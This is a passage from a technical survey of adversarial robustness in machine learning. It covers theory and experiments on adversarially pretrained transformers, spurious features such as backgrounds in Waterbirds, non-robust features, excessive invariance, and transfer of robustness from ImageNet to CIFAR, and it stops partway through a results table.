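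*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) contains the first proof of this kind. In each of its d pre-training tasks, a different "strong" feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and every other feature correlates only weakly with the label. If there are 20 features and the weak ones average 0.05 in size, ordinary training gives a linear classifier equal weight on all 20. An attacker can then reduce the classifier's average margin to zero by changing each feature by about 0.098, even though the strong feature has size 1. Adversarial training moves all the weight to the strong feature, which protects the classifier on that task but fails on the next, where a different feature is strong.

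No fixed linear classifier can therefore be robust on all the tasks. A transformer can do better because it can infer from the demonstrations which features are strong. Kumano and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step, learns to do this through adversarial pre-training. The result also holds for new tasks with several strong features and some irrelevant ones, unless fragile features vastly outnumber robust ones. But it doesn't guarantee robust accuracy, because it concerns only the average margin under attack, which a few very confident correct answers can keep positive while many other answers are wrong.

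### The optimal robust rule

Kumano closed this gap for tasks in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y · U a, with a drawn from N(μ, Σ).

The two clouds have the same shape and are centred at Uμ and −Uμ. The mean μ and the covariance Σ are the same in every task. Tasks differ only in U, a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) that sets the directions of the features. The attacker can move the query by at most ε in Euclidean length. ε must be smaller than the length of μ, since otherwise the attacker could move both centres to the same point.

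In the task's own coordinates z = Uᵀx, the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack predicts the sign of wᵀz, where

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ, and τ is the number for which τ‖w‖₂ = ε.

Closely related formulas predate Kumano's paper. To see why no classifier can do better than w, suppose the attacker pushes each point toward the other class by τw, which has length ε. This moves the centres from ±μ to ±(μ − τw), which equals ±Σw. The best ordinary rule for clouds centred there has weights Σ⁻¹Σw = w, so no classifier, linear or not, can beat w against this attack. The attack is also the worst one for w, because it pushes straight along the weights.

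In a simple example, two features have means μ = (1, 0.3) and variances 1 and 0.01. The first feature is strong but noisy, with a mean one standard deviation from zero. The second is faint but consistent, because its mean is three standard deviations from zero. Without an attacker, τ is zero and the best weights are (1, 30), so the faint feature supplies nine tenths of the average score.

Now let the attacker move the query by up to 0.5. Solving for τ gives about 0.68, and the weights become about (0.60, 0.44). The rule treats each feature as if its variance were 0.68 higher. This hardly matters for the noisy feature but makes the faint one look almost 70 times as variable as it is, and its share of the average score falls to 18%. Kumano's formula for the error of a linear rule gives these accuracies:

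| Rule | Weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | (1, 30) | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| Strong feature only | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Weights equal to μ | (1, 0.3) | 86.2% | 71.5% |
| Best under attack | (0.60, 0.44) | 88.8% | 72.5% |

The standard rule fails because a shift of 0.5 moves the faint feature's mean from 0.3 to −0.2, two standard deviations onto the wrong side. The robust rule still uses the faint feature, and it outperforms a rule that ignores that feature, both with and without an attacker.

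### How a transformer finds the rule

The optimal weights depend only on μ, Σ and the budget. Clean demonstrations contain information about μ and Σ in the new task's coordinates, and adversarial pre-training can build the budget into the transformer's weights. The transformer therefore needs no attacked examples from the new task.

In Kumano's construction, one layer of linear attention produces weights proportional to μ. Each further layer multiplies by the demonstrations' covariance structure once more, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. Let r be the number of different variances that Σ has along directions in which the class means differ. The optimal weights are always a combination of the first r of these vectors, so r layers are enough to produce those weights. In the example, r is 2 and the weights are about 1.47μ − 0.87Σμ. Fewer layers can still come close, since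 with one layer the rule (1, 0.3) is within one percentage point of the best robust accuracy.

A transformer with enough layers can use the same weights for every rotation and, with high probability, have a robust error at most a constant divided by N above the lowest possible error, where N is the number of demonstrations. The estimated direction of w is off by on the order of 1/√N. Because w is the optimum, a small deviation from it raises the error by only about the square of that deviation, which gives 1/N.

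Pre-training also has to find this setting. If it minimises the average adversarial loss over T tasks, the excess error on a new task is at most of order

1/√T + 1/N.

More demonstrations cannot make up for too few pre-training tasks, or the reverse. Cutting the first term to a tenth takes 100 times as many tasks, while cutting the second to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations. The theorem is about the parameter setting with the lowest training loss, which practical training may not reach. Kumano's proof that gradient-based training reaches it covers only two layers with r at most 2, when training adjusts a single matrix in the last layer.

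Under ordinary pre-training, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, the transformer with the lowest clean loss learns the rule Σ⁻¹μ. If r is at least 2 and the attacker has any nonzero budget, its robust error stays above the optimum by a fixed amount, which is 67 percentage points in the example. If r is 1, the standard and robust weights point in the same direction, so adversarial pre-training has no benefit.

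### The price of robustness

Kumano also proved that an adversarially pre-trained transformer has lower clean accuracy whenever r is at least 2 and the budget is above zero, even with unlimited data. In the example, clean accuracy falls from 99.9% to 88.8%.

Robustness also requires more demonstrations. Kumano considers inputs with many dimensions, where the distance between the classes grows like √d and the attacker can cancel all but a constant amount of it. One demonstration is then enough to come within a fixed distance of the best clean error, but coming equally close to the best robust error takes on the order of √d demonstrations. Without an attack, the margin is so large that a rough estimate of the direction separating the classes is enough. Under attack, only a small margin remains, and the estimation error from N demonstrations removes about √d/N of it, so N has to grow like √d.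 A hundredfold increase in dimension would require about ten times as many demonstrations.

Simulations with 100 dimensions, ten layers and 1,000 pre-training tasks show both drawbacks. The attacker's budget was 0.8, compared with a mean of length 1.96. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary pre-training | Adversarial pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% / 63.5% | 84.8% / 67.8% |
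| 100 | 98.0% / 45.1% | 93.6% / 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% / 45.1% | 94.0% / 77.6% |

After ordinary pre-training, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 100 raised clean accuracy but lowered average robust accuracy, though robust accuracy varied widely between runs. The drop probably occurred because more data helped the model identify the faint, consistent features and rely on them more.

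### How far the results reach

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on real photographs. In each task, the model had to distinguish two classes using 50 demonstrations of each, and none of the test classes had appeared in pre-training. On Caltech-256, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

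These gains look better than they are, since a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 50% on such tasks with or without an attack. On Tiny ImageNet the robust model barely beats that. The attack budget was fairly large, equal in length to changing every colour value of a 64 by 64 image by about 5 levels. The transformers received 512 summary numbers for each image instead of the image itself, and the attacker changed those numbers. The experiment suggests that the effect isn't limited to Gaussian data, but provides little evidence about large pre-trained image networks.

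The theorem covers only new tasks that are rotated versions of the old ones, with the same μ, Σ and budget. The model can therefore learn the right procedure in pre-training and needs the demonstrations only to find the directions. If a model had simply stored the coefficients 1.47 and −0.87 from the example and then met a task in which the strong feature had variance 4 instead of 1, it would give that feature a weight of about −2.0, which has the wrong sign. Real transformers may not fail this way, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Kumano lists tasks with different means or covariances, and non-Gaussian inputs, as open problems.

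The proofs also require linear attention and demonstrations that no attacker has altered. Kumano cites other researchers' work in which an attacker who could alter the demonstrations made a transformer give an arbitrary output for a clean query. Finally, the proofs assume that each feature has the same relation to the label in the demonstrations as in the query. The faint feature in the example is fragile, but it misleads only if an attacker changes it, whereas the background in Waterbirds can point to the wrong label without an attacker.

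## Why a smooth classifier can still depend on a shortcut

Adversarial robustness limits how much a classifier's output changes when a single image changes. Stability against spurious correlations depends on how often each spurious feature occurs with each label across a dataset. The Waterbirds training and test sets contain the same four groups in different proportions, so a shortcut learned in training can fail at test time even though the images themselves have not changed, and adversarial robustness does not prevent this.

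### How a large spurious feature provides robustness

For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the margin test takes a simpler form. If a classifier predicts the sign of a score h(x) with Lipschitz constant L, no attack within the budget ε can change the prediction when

|h(x)| > L · ε.

A classifier can get a margin |h(x)| that is large compared with L by using a feature that differs greatly between the classes. Backgrounds often differ this much because they fill much of the image. An extractor that encodes the background smoothly can therefore satisfy the sensitivity bound of Nern and colleagues.

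A small example shows how strongly a smooth classifier can depend on a shortcut. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is x₁ = 0.5y. The spurious feature x₂ is +4 or −4, and its sign agrees with the label 95% of the time. The attacker can move the point (x₁, x₂) by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.

The core rule predicts the label from the sign of x₁, and the spurious rule predicts it from the sign of x₂. Both have Lipschitz constant 1. The core rule is always right on clean data, but its margin is only 0.5, so the attacker can flip every prediction. The spurious rule has a margin of 4, so no attack within the budget changes its predictions. It is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, but always wrong on the minority groups.

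No other classifier can do better under this attack. When x₂ is +4, examples with label +1 lie at (0.5, 4) and examples with label −1 lie at (−0.5, 4). These points are 1 apart, so the attacker can move either one onto the other. A classifier that labels both correctly fails on both under attack, and a classifier that withstands the attack at one point must mislabel the other. To get the highest robust accuracy, a classifier must withstand the attack at the more common point, where the spurious feature agrees with the label. The same argument applies when x₂ is −4. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 95%, and every classifier that reaches 95% mislabels all the minority examples even without an attack.

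The conflict depends on the budget. The table adds a rule that relies mainly on the core feature and slightly on the spurious one:

| Rule: sign of | Clean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.4 | Budget 0.6 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| x₁ + 0.05x₂ | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| x₂ | 95% | 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

At a budget of 0.4, the core rule is best on every measure. At 0.6, the mixed rule is as robust as the shortcut and gets every clean example right, but training that rewarded only robust accuracy would not favor it over the shortcut. At 1, only the shortcut is robust.

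### What a distance between classes guarantees

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved a general version of the result at 0.4. If examples of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, some classifier gets every example right and withstands every perturbation smaller than r. For two classes, its score is

h(x) = ( distance to the nearest −1 example − distance to the nearest +1 example ) / 2r.

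Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so h has Lipschitz constant 1/r. On every example the score has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1, which gives the required margin. In the two-feature example the classes are 1 apart, so the guarantee covers perturbations smaller than 0.5.

Yang and colleagues also measured these distances in image datasets. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Half of that is 27 colour levels, more than three times the usual perturbation budget of 8. MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet were also separated enough for the usual budgets, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. They conclude that robustness and accuracy are compatible on these datasets, and that the trade-off seen in practice comes from existing training methods.

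A classifier can still rely on a shortcut when the data is well separated, because separation covers only the combinations of features that the dataset contains. Suppose the two-feature example had no minority examples. The remaining points, (0.5, 4) and (−0.5, −4), are about 8.06 apart, so the formula gives a smooth classifier that is perfect on this data and robust to perturbations of up to about 4.03. But this classifier assigns each input to the nearer point, which gets every minority example wrong. For example, it mislabels (−0.5, 4) as +1, because that input is 1 away from the +1 point and 8 away from the −1 point.

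### Why adversarial training can favour spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues showed that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features even when ordinary training would ignore them. They analysed linear regression, which predicts a number Y from features X:

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W.

Here ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the inner product of the features X with the true weights θ*, and W is random noise. Only the core features have nonzero true weights. The features are Gaussian with covariance Σ, and the spurious features correlate with the core ones. With unlimited data, ordinary training recovers θ* and so gives the spurious features no weight.

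An attacker who can change the features by up to ε in the ℓp norm changes this. The expected squared error under attack follows in three steps:

1. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy-Schwarz to other norms, limits this change to ε‖θ‖_q. The norm ‖θ‖_q is the dual of the attacker's norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.
2. Some perturbation reaches this limit, and the attacker can choose its sign to push the prediction away from Y. The attack therefore adds ε‖θ‖_q to the absolute error, and the squared error becomes (|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
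3. The clean error Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ is Gaussian with mean zero. If its standard deviation is σ, its average absolute value is √(2/π)·σ, or about 0.80σ. Expanding the square and averaging gives the adversarial loss.

L_adv = σ² + 2·√(2/π)·σ·ε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²

The variance σ² equals (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) plus the noise variance, so ordinary accuracy favours weights close to θ*. The other two terms favour weights with a small dual norm, and spreading weight over correlated features can reduce that norm.

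Suppose a model has a weight of 1 on a core feature, and half of that weight shifts to a spurious feature. The dual norm of the weights falls from 1 to 0.71 under ℓ2 attacks, where it is the ℓ2 norm, and to 0.5 under ℓ1 attacks, where it is the largest absolute weight. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it is the sum of the absolute weights, which stays at 1.

To see whether the saving is worth the loss of accuracy, let both features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, let the noise have variance 0.01, and set ε to 1. The formula gives these expected squared errors:

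| Weights (core, spurious) | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.45 |

Splitting the weight makes the clean error six times as large but lowers the error under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. If the correlation reversed to −0.9, the split model's clean error would rise to 0.96, while the core model's would stay at 0.01.

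Moayeri and colleagues explain the result as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, the attacker uses the whole perturbation budget on them and leaves the spurious features untouched. The spurious features then become relatively more informative, so the model does better by using both kinds. This reasoning does not apply to an ℓ∞ attacker, who can shift every feature by ε at once and so can attack the spurious features without weakening the attack on the core ones.

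A model can benefit from a shortcut even under ℓ∞ attacks if the spurious feature's values are large enough. If they are three times as large, a weight of 0.17 has the same effect as 0.5 did before. The sum of the weights falls to 0.67 and the error under attack falls to 0.77, compared with 1.17 for the core model. In the two-feature classification example, the spurious feature is eight times as large as the core feature, so using the shortcut would also be better under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 1.

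In simulations with two core and three spurious features, larger ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets also moved more weight to the spurious features, while ℓ∞ budgets did so only when those features had a larger scale. Under large ℓ1 budgets, the spurious features' share of the squared weights levelled off at their share of the features, because only the largest weight affects the dual norm and the best model therefore has equal weights. When Moayeri and colleagues disrupted the correlations, performance always dropped more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones.

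### Where the linear theory stops

The theorem assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input. This fits a bird in front of a background better than an object whose colour is spurious, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. The theorem also assumes Gaussian data and describes the best possible weights for unlimited data, which a network trained on a limited number of images may not reach. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but they also found that most of the twenty adversarially trained networks they evaluated relied more on backgrounds.

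The model is also limited because ordinary training in it produces no reliance on spurious features, so adversarial training can only increase that reliance. Real networks already rely on backgrounds after ordinary training. For example, Sagawa and colleagues' network had a worst-group accuracy of 60% on Waterbirds. A theory that allows for this could also predict that adversarial training reduces the reliance.

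Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse such a case in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They classify data with one core feature and one spurious feature, both noisy, so the best ordinary classifier uses both. To keep the mathematics manageable, they fit a linear classifier to clean data, perturb the data once against it, and fit a second classifier to the result. They then compare the two classifiers' accuracy on clean test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

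The effect on test accuracy depended on the strength of the correlation and on how well each feature separated the classes relative to its noise. If the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes better, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could lower test accuracy. But ℓ∞ perturbations could raise test accuracy if the correlation was moderate, or if the core feature separated the classes better.

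A plausible explanation is that an ℓ∞ attacker shifts both features by the same amount. Suppose both have a typical size of 1, but the core feature always agrees with the label and the spurious feature agrees only 70% of the time. The spurious feature's average contribution in the direction of the label is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A shift of 0.01 removes 2.5% of that contribution but only 1% of the core feature's, so the spurious feature looks relatively less useful in the perturbed data.

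This fits the role of scale in the regression theorem. Wang and colleagues set every feature's variance to 1 in their main calculations, so the feature that separates the classes better is also the larger one. They found similar patterns when they perturbed the data at every training step, as in real adversarial training. However, all their experiments used linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features, so they show that a decrease is possible but not how often it occurs in image networks.

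### Whether adversarial weakness comes from spurious features

Some researchers hold that spurious correlations make networks vulnerable to attack. If so, making a network robust should also make it rely less on shortcuts. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) argues for this view with a causal graph. In the graph, two groups of causes produce an image: its content, which determines the label, and its style, which covers everything else. Content and style are independent overall, but they become correlated once the image is known, because both helped to produce it. A network can therefore learn an association between style and label. The paper concludes that attacks work by changing this association, and that networks are vulnerable because they rely on it too much.

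Zhang and colleagues' argument assumes that attacks leave the content unchanged, since people don't notice the perturbations. But an attack can also shift a core feature slightly, and a network can overreact to that shift. Their training method improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This only weakly supports the causal explanation, because they note that the method closely resembles ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, which don't depend on that explanation.

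*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) takes a causal approach, defining robustness as performance that holds across environments. It recommends relying on the causes of the label because they remain predictive when the environment changes. This advice is sound when the background changes, but it doesn't carry over to norm-bounded attacks, which can disturb the cause while leaving the background intact. In the two-feature example, the attacker can overturn the core feature but not the spurious one.

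*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) explains adversarial vulnerability using a different distinction, though people often treat the two explanations as the same. The paper calls a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each input, and non-robust otherwise. On this account, networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse.

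To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to some other class, and then gave the image that class as its label. A perturbed picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on the original test set:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Test accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
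|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward a class fixed by the original label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the visible content was systematically misleading, since every dog might be labeled "cat". The networks still learned enough from the perturbations to score far above the 10% expected from guessing on normal CIFAR-10 images. The attacks must therefore have added patterns that also predict the label in ordinary photographs.

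This does not show that those patterns are spurious in the sense of a Waterbirds background. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and on such images both core and spurious features predict the label. Whether a feature is fragile and whether it is spurious are separate matters, and all four combinations are possible. These hypothetical features of bird photographs illustrate them:

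| | Too large for the attack to reverse | Small enough for the attack to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Determines the label | The bird's overall shape | A faint plumage pattern that distinguishes two species |
| Only accompanies the label | Water or forest behind the bird | Faint noise from the camera used at one lake |

Attacks can exploit both features in the right-hand column, and a change of location can make both features in the bottom row unreliable. Adversarial training discourages the classifier from using camera noise, which helps with both problems. But it also discourages use of the plumage pattern, and it does not discourage use of the background. The Gaussian example from Kumano's work contains a fragile feature whose link to the label never changes, so a classifier can be highly vulnerable to attack without any spurious correlation.

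The earlier paper *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains why many researchers expected robust features to be the right ones. It found that robust networks' representations align better with human perception. It also proved that robustness can reduce accuracy in a simple setting where, as Yang and colleagues describe it, one feature equals the label except for occasional errors and many weak features each carry a little information. Adversarial training favours the strong feature over the weak ones. This is an improvement if the strong feature is the bird's shape, but the strong feature could also be a background that matches the label 95% of the time.

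Moayeri and colleagues tested the opposing view by adding a spurious feature to CIFAR-10. They raised every value in the red channel by 0.25 for images from five of the classes, and every value in the green channel by the same amount for the other five. They swapped the colours in a small share of images, and varied this share to control the strength of the correlation. They then trained networks normally and attacked them on test images with the same correlation.

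Stronger correlations raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as they raised clean accuracy. A shift of 0.25 is about 64 colour levels, so an attacker limited to 8 levels cannot hide it. Changing the lighting instead of the colour had a similar effect. These experiments show that a spurious feature can make a network more robust as long as the correlation holds. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't rule out that other, fainter spurious features make networks vulnerable.

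### Later evidence on non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. These features helped little in self-supervised training, in which a network learns without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of images. Robust and natural features remained useful across several such methods. The researchers therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. This makes non-robust features seem more like spurious correlations, but a feature that only supervised training can exploit may still predict the label in new surroundings, whereas an image's background may not.

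Other attacks may not exploit any general feature of the data, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for in a footnote. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, the attack had probably altered features that all the networks use. If it didn't, they called the attack image an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploits a flaw specific to one set of weights. Weak attacks on ordinary networks produced many bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered shared features.

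Crawford and colleagues deliberately produced attack images that did not fool the copies. Small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes returned about 86% of these images to their original label, whereas ordinary attack images kept their false label about 95% of the time. Adversarial training both protected against bugs and made features harder to manipulate. Some of the robustness it provides may therefore come from removing blind spots, which need not affect how much a network relies on core or spurious features.

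Crawford and colleagues also repeated another experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build training images containing mainly the features that network relied on. In the original work, ordinary training on these images produced some robustness. In the repetition, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the images still contained non-robust features, so removing such features from a dataset is evidently harder than the original experiment suggested.

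### When a prediction should change but doesn't

If a network relies on the background and ignores the bird, replacing a gull with a woodpecker in front of the same lake would change the correct label but might not change the prediction. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this failure to respond to a relevant change excessive invariance. They distinguish it from the excessive sensitivity that standard attacks exploit, where an irrelevant change alters the prediction.

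To demonstrate this, they built a network that can run backwards. Its output consists of the class scores and a second set of numbers that the classifier ignores. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. An approximate version of the attack also worked on a standard network.

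Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the cross-entropy loss. Once a network predicts the training labels well from a few features, using the rest of the relevant information does little to reduce the loss. Their paper proposes an extra training term that penalises label information in the numbers the classifier ignores. A network that learns so narrowly may rely on a shortcut, but it can also be too invariant because it uses only some of the core features.

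Norm-bounded robustness can make this failure worse, as Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied it on MNIST with 40 human evaluators in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They edited digits within an ℓ∞ budget so that people would read them as different digits. With a budget of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 88% of their hand-edited images had this effect.

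One network was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any perturbation of up to 0.4, but it agreed with the evaluators on only 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof is correct, but it defines a correct prediction as one that matches the original image's label, even if the digit has become a different one.

An ordinary network was also unreliable on such images, but less so. For successful edits within a budget of 0.3, its labels matched people's 33% of the time, while those of a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. The comparison is based on a few dozen images of simple digits.

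These edits also show a limitation of the distances Yang and colleagues measured. MNIST training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart, so by the theorem a classifier can label all of those images correctly and still withstand perturbations of about 0.37. Yet automated edits of only 0.3 changed how people read 21 of 100 digits. The edited digits lie between the images in the dataset, like the missing minority examples in the two-feature case.

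Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can be too robust and still accurate on ordinary test data. In their mathematical model, the core feature is half the label's size. The spurious feature is twice as large as the core feature and nearly always agrees with the label in the collected data. Perturbations of 0.5 or more can change the true label, but a rule based on the spurious feature withstands ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.99. They call such features overly robust. In the two-feature example, an attacker with a budget of 1 can likewise turn a core feature of 0.5 into −0.5, so a robust prediction ignores a real change of class.

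One remedy is to randomise the spurious feature during training, for instance by placing each bird on many backgrounds. In the two-feature example, this would make x₂ useless and lower the best possible robust accuracy at a budget of 1 from 95% to 50%. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues added small random rotations and shifts during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the edited digits, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

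The perturbation budgets usually used for photographs are too small to turn most objects into something else. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the standard budget, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. But adversarial training with a small budget can still make a network insensitive to meaningful changes well beyond that budget. On MNIST, even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were worse than an ordinary network at recognising larger edits that changed the digit.

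## Experiments that pre-train on one task and test robustness on another

The theorems show that robustness can carry over to a new task, but they don't show how much of it real image networks keep. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this in 2019, using adversarial training on both the source and target tasks. Some later studies trained on clean target images, measured clean accuracy instead of robust accuracy, or dropped adversarial pre-training. Others replaced adversarial attacks with ordinary image corruption or updated only some of the weights.

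### Adversarial training on both tasks

In 2018, other researchers questioned the value of pre-training because a network trained from random weights for long enough reached the same clean accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that pre-training would still help robust accuracy, because adversarial training overfits badly. Wide CIFAR-10 networks could correctly classify every attacked training image but only 45.8% of attacked test images. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to close this gap with data from another task, although closing it was thought to require much more data from the target task.

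They shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and adversarially pre-trained a network on all 1,000 classes. They then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five epochs (passes through the training data). They trained the comparison networks adversarially from random weights for 100 epochs. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 10 PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

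| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from random weights | 87.3% / 45.8% | 59.1% / 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1% / 57.4% | 59.2% / 33.5% |

Pre-training raised robust accuracy by 11.6 and 9.2 percentage points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether part of the gain came from overlap between the tasks, since ImageNet includes many dog breeds and "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class. When they removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the experiment with a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points.

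They also kept the pre-trained extractor fixed and adversarially trained only a new head. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than when a whole network was adversarially trained from random weights. The extractor had not been trained on any CIFAR images, so its features must have been fairly robust on photographs outside its training data.

The type of attack used in pre-training mattered. Hendrycks and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which push an image toward any wrong class. Pre-training with targeted attacks, which push it toward a particular wrong class, or without attacks did not produce substantial robustness.

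The gain shrank under stronger attacks but did not disappear. With 100 PGD steps instead of 20, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 57.2%. This offers limited reassurance because, as Croce and Hein point out, the number of steps is a poor measure of a PGD attack's strength. When an outside evaluator also restarted the 100-step attack from 1,000 random points per image, robust accuracy fell to 52.9%.

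That figure comes from 1,000 test images, so its sampling error is about 3 points either way. It is 7.1 points above the comparison network's 45.8%, which was measured only against the weaker 20-step attack. The same restarts would probably have lowered the comparison figure too, so the real gain is probably larger.

### Clean training on the target task

The head-only experiment still trained the head on attacked CIFAR images. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) used no adversarial training on the target task, so any robustness had to come from pre-training.

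They first located the robustness within adversarially trained CIFAR networks. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights, and retrained those on clean images from the same dataset. Robust accuracy was unchanged when they reset only the final blocks, but dropped suddenly as they reset more. The robustness therefore depended on the feature extractor, which is consistent with Nern and colleagues' bound.

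Shafahi and colleagues then trained linear probes on clean images from other tasks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Source and target task | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary extractor | Robust extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.1% / 0% | 72.1% / 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.7% / 0% | 41.6% / 11.6% |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes to the other half | 8/255 | 71.4% / 0% | 58.5% / 15.9% |
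| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.5% / 0% | 88.3% / 22.7% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.8% / 0.1% | 68.9% / 15.2% |

The ordinary extractors had practically no robust accuracy, so nearly all the robust accuracy in the last column comes from adversarial pre-training. But the linear probes reached only about two fifths to half of the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training directly on the target task. Direct training gave 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 22.8% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 53.1% and 29.5% at 5/255 on images enlarged for the ImageNet architecture.

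Results on enlarged images also differ between studies. The ImageNet extractor of Nern and colleagues had 16% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255, compared with 22.7% here at the larger budget of 5/255. The studies used different networks, and the details of the attack may also matter. An attacker who alters a copy enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels controls about 150,000 values, rather than the 3,072 in the original image, and can do more damage.

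Shafahi and colleagues also replaced the linear head with deeper ones. On an ordinary ImageNet extractor, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD seemed to rise from 0% with a linear head to 6.6% with five hidden layers. They suspected that the gradient had vanished, and an attack with a different loss brought robust accuracy back to 0%. Deeper heads on the robust extractor stayed robust under this second attack.

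When the target dataset, CIFAR-100, had very few images per class, training the head on clean images gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust, though it used about three times as much compute.

### A penalty for changing the features

Linear probing on a robust extractor lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 points compared with an ordinary extractor. Full fine-tuning can recover clean accuracy, but it can also destroy the robustness, as the CIFAR-100 extractor of Nern and colleagues showed. Shafahi and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

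loss on (x, y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g₀(x)‖₂

Here g₀ is the original robust extractor and g is the one being fine-tuned. They trained only the head for the first 10,000 steps and then all the weights for another 10,000. A larger λ keeps the new features closer to the old ones. The results for CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, were:

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
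| λ = 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
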